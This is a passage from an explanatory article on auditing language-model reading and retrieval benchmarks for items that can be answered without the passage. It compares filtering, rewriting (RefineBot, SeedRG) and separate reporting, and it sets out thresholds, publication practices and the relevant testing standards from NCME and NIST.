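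| Model | Accuracy on the remaining items |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the filtering | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

GPT-5.6 got more than half of the remaining items right, a problem that Haiku's score alone did not reveal. Weaker models also mostly scored near chance. GPT-5.6's knowledge of law may have let it recognise a true legal statement among false ones. That is a legitimate skill for a judge, but in a reading test, the equivalent would let a model answer without reading the passage.

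Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer items will survive.

A filter that doesn't use models' answers avoids part of the selection effect. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench using statistics about the correct answers, such as whether an object's size was close to the average for its type. For one model trained on similar questions, accuracy fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

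In several trials, they also removed 54% of the questions at random, which left the difference at 12.4 points on average. So the improvement came from which questions they removed, not how many. The improvement was large for only two of the models they tested, the two that had scored highest without the videos. This control takes little effort, and anyone who filters a benchmark should run it.

### Rewriting the answer options

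Rewriting keeps the number of items and the range of subjects, but the new wording can introduce new flaws. Burgess and colleagues built MicroVQA with an automatic rewriter called RefineBot. One copy of a language model answered an item without its image and explained how it chose its answer. A second copy rewrote the question and the distractors so that strategy would no longer work, and a third checked that the meaning hadn't changed. The cycle repeated until the first copy got the item wrong. An item passed only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both missed it in repeated attempts, and items that never passed kept their earlier wording.

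The rewriting made the benchmark much harder. The table compares the final version with one the researchers had made from the same material using a simple prompt.

| Model | Simple version, without / with images | Final version, without / with images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% / 91.4% | 46.0% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.4% / 88.5% | 47.2% / 51.1% |

Scores fell by about 40 points in both conditions, but the images contributed hardly more than before. They added about 6 points for Claude, up from 3, and about 4 for Gemini, down from 6. For these models, RefineBot had made the questions harder without making them depend much more on the images.

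The models may have been bad at interpreting microscope images. Half of the 30 Claude errors the researchers examined by hand were mainly errors of perception. In Asadi and colleagues' later tests, images added 37 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same benchmark. A small gain from the images can therefore mean either that the items can be answered without them or that the model can't use them, and only testing a more capable model can distinguish the two.

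Rewriting can also overcorrect. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in about 200 exam items with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was a true statement of law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The rewritten set is still biased, because anyone who learns that the most attractive option is usually wrong can exploit the pattern. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker audit likewise found that repairs to existing benchmarks had introduced new flaws.

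### Replacing the facts

New distractors can't help if a model already knows the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, changed the facts instead. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for relevant documents and giving them to a model along with the question. Their method, SeedRG, starts from an existing question, its answer and its documents:

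1. A model lists the people, places and other entities involved and draws a graph of how they are related. The graph shows which facts a reader has to combine.
2. It replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, for example one composer with another.
3. It makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the documents.
4. It draws the graph again, and rejects the new item if the structure has changed.
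5. It asks the new question three times without the documents. If any reply contains the right answer, it rejects the item and tries other replacements.

In one example, a question about the singer with the lowest voice in the group Cosmos becomes a question about a group called Aetherius, with a new singer as the answer. Each question can have many such replacements, so the benchmark's owner can produce a new version when the old one leaks.

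For comparison, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to write new questions of the same kind that could be answered only from the documents. Three stronger models took the tests. These are the results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Original, without / with documents | Written afresh, without / with | SeedRG, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% / 84% | 19% / 69% | 1.4% / 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% / 93% | 31% / 78% | 14% / 73% |
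| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% / 81% | 18% / 64% | 4% / 51% |

SeedRG was much better at preventing answers from memory than instructing a model to write questions that require the documents. A model given that instruction may still choose a familiar subject. For example, one of the new questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

Accuracy with the right documents provided also fell sharply, especially for GPT-5. Either the models had been using memory to make up for weak reading, or the rewriting had damaged the items.

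Memory alone is an unlikely explanation. Of the 74 original HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 got 37 right without the documents and 62 with them, so it must have used the documents to answer at least 25 of the 37 it didn't know. If SeedRG had only removed the help from memory, GPT-5 should still have answered about 25 of those correctly. It got 32 rewritten questions right in total, which would leave only 7 from the 37 it used to know. It is hard to see why GPT-5 would read the documents so much worse when the original subject was familiar.

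The rewriting could have damaged items by removing knowledge that a reader needs. Suppose a passage says that Marta was born in Porto, and the question asks for her nationality. A reader who knows that Porto is in Portugal can answer it. If the rewriter replaces Porto with an invented town and Portuguese with another nationality, the graph's structure stays the same, but the reader can no longer work out the answer. Neither of SeedRG's checks would catch this, because neither tests whether someone who has the documents can find the answer.

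Damaged items can't explain the whole drop either. With the documents, Claude correctly answered 54 of the same 74 rewritten questions. GPT-5 missed at least 22 of those 54, which were presumably answerable. It may have been confused by the unfamiliar names, declined to answer more often, or worded correct answers in a way that was marked wrong.

Unfamiliar facts don't have to lower scores this much. Tighidet and colleagues' invented facts, which took about 200 hours to prepare, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 3.4 points. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that the quality of the rewriting accounts for a good part of the drop in scores with SeedRG.

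SeedRG may still be useful for comparing search methods. With GPT-5 answering, four methods scored within 3 points of one another on the original HotpotQA questions but were spread over 18 points on the rewritten ones. With Claude, the spread grew only from 9 points to 11. Liu and colleagues also rewrote another dataset four times and found the results fairly stable.

Anyone who uses the method should add a sixth step, in which people answer a sample of the rewritten items with the documents in front of them. A model is a poor substitute, since dropping every item it gets wrong would also remove items that are hard but fair.

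### Keeping the items and reporting them separately

The owner can also leave the benchmark as it is and publish accuracy both with and without the passages. The difference between the two scores is calculated from every item, so it has no selection effect. Old scores remain comparable with new ones, and the mix of subjects and question types stays the same.

Removing questions can narrow a test, as it would have narrowed Liang's exam. Messick calls this *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that a test covers too little of the skill it is meant to measure. He counts it as one of the two main threats to validity, the other being construct-irrelevant variance.

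An owner who also wants a separate score for the items that need the passage should choose those items once, using models that aren't in the comparison. If each model had its own list, the scores would come from different items.

Separate reporting is the best first step for most existing benchmarks because it is reversible and requires only one extra run per model. However, it doesn't repair the benchmark or show how a model would do on a better test, and people will tend to quote whichever number is higher. The owner can then remove an item once a person has found the giveaway and can't fix it, or rewrite the item if the passage is good and the test would suffer without a question of that type.

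### What an audit should run

An audit needs every model run with and without the passages, using the two prompts, rotated options and control items described earlier. It should also include:

- a choices-only run if the items have options
- a baseline trained on part of the benchmark
- a few models that take no part in choosing items, to check the repaired version
- a random removal of the same number of items, if the owner removes any

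If rotating the options is too expensive, the auditor should at least calculate the score a model would get from its position preferences alone. In Ovcharov's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the question. Position preference could explain nearly all of this apparent small leak, because the model chose A 92% of the time and A was often correct. That preference alone would have given it a score of 28.7%.

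### How to set the thresholds

The owner should set the threshold according to how many sound items they are willing to lose and how many options each item has. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses one threshold for all the benchmarks it filters, dropping an item if models without the images average at least two thirds on it. This rule and another, which drops items every model got right, removed 30% of 386,324 items. If nine models guessed independently, they would reach two thirds on about 1% of four-option items but 25% of yes/no items, so the same threshold would discard a much larger share of sound yes/no items by chance.

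These calculations assume that models guess at random, which real models don't do. Ovcharov's rule of five correct answers out of eight should remove only 2.7% of sound items, but a model's fixed preferences could raise that figure. The control items can be used to test this directly: if the rule would remove 5 of 100, its losses are probably acceptable, but if it would remove 30, it is too aggressive.

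No single cut-off works for a whole benchmark, because the right one depends on how the scores are used. A 10-point difference in the models' no-passage accuracy is a serious problem if someone wants to treat a 5-point lead as evidence of better reading, but it may not matter much if the benchmark is meant only to separate very weak readers from very good ones.

### What to publish

An entry for the invented model A might read: "82% with passages, 55% without, chance 25%; difference 27 points, plus or minus 3.5; 12 refusals without passages, scored as random guesses." Alongside such entries, the owner should publish:

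- each model's answer to each item in both conditions, with the exact model version and prompts
- which items share a passage, so that others can calculate the uncertainty properly
- the rule for flagging items, and how many control items it flagged
- a list of removed and rewritten items, with the reason for each
- the number of items of each type before and after the repair
- the scores of at least one model that had no part in the repair

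Other people can use the answers to individual items to apply a different threshold without rerunning everything. The owner of a private test can publish item numbers and results without the questions.

Lists of flagged items are less stable than overall accuracy. When Ovcharov reran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a different service, the models changed their answers on 5–7% of the items, but their overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.2 points. A flag is therefore a reason to check an item but doesn't prove that the item is faulty.

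### When to repeat the audit

The owner should run each new model without the passages before publishing its score. An audit from last year can't show how well this year's model answers without them, as GPT-5.6's result on the filtered exam illustrates. The owner should also repeat the run after any change to the questions, options or prompts.

Each round of filtering changes the benchmark. If the owner removes 200 more items in 2027, scores from 2026 are no longer comparable with new ones. The owner should number each version and keep older models' answers to recalculate their scores on the remaining items. Once too few items are left, adding new passages is better than filtering again.

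### What official standards ask for

The main professional guide for testing people is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American organisations. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, the current edition dates from 2014 and has been free to read since 2021. A revision is under way, and *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* reports views on what should change.

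The *Standards* ask developers to provide evidence for the way they interpret scores, and to consider whether a test measures more or less than it is meant to. A no-passage run gives direct evidence about whether it measures more, and counting question types before and after filtering helps show whether it measures less. The *Standards* also tell developers who choose items mainly by their statistical results to check that choice on new data. B-Clean's comparison doesn't do this, because it tests the same three models that were used to choose the items.

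*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, which took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Under the draft, evaluators should define what they want to measure and then choose a benchmark that fits. Checking whether a benchmark fits a claim about reading should include a run without the passages. The guide is voluntary, so a developer can publish a reading score without doing that run.

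NIST has also published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrated them with 22 leading language models. These methods can show whether the difference between 82% and 55% is larger than chance would produce. But a precise score can still measure the wrong thing, and no analysis of the 82% alone would show that the model scores 55% without the passages.

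A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, covers how to run automated evaluations but excludes how to build them and how to interpret the results. This flaw enters a benchmark when it is built and misleads readers when they interpret the results. An evaluator could follow the document's advice and still report a reading score that depends little on the passage, so for now benchmark owners have to set the stricter standard themselves.
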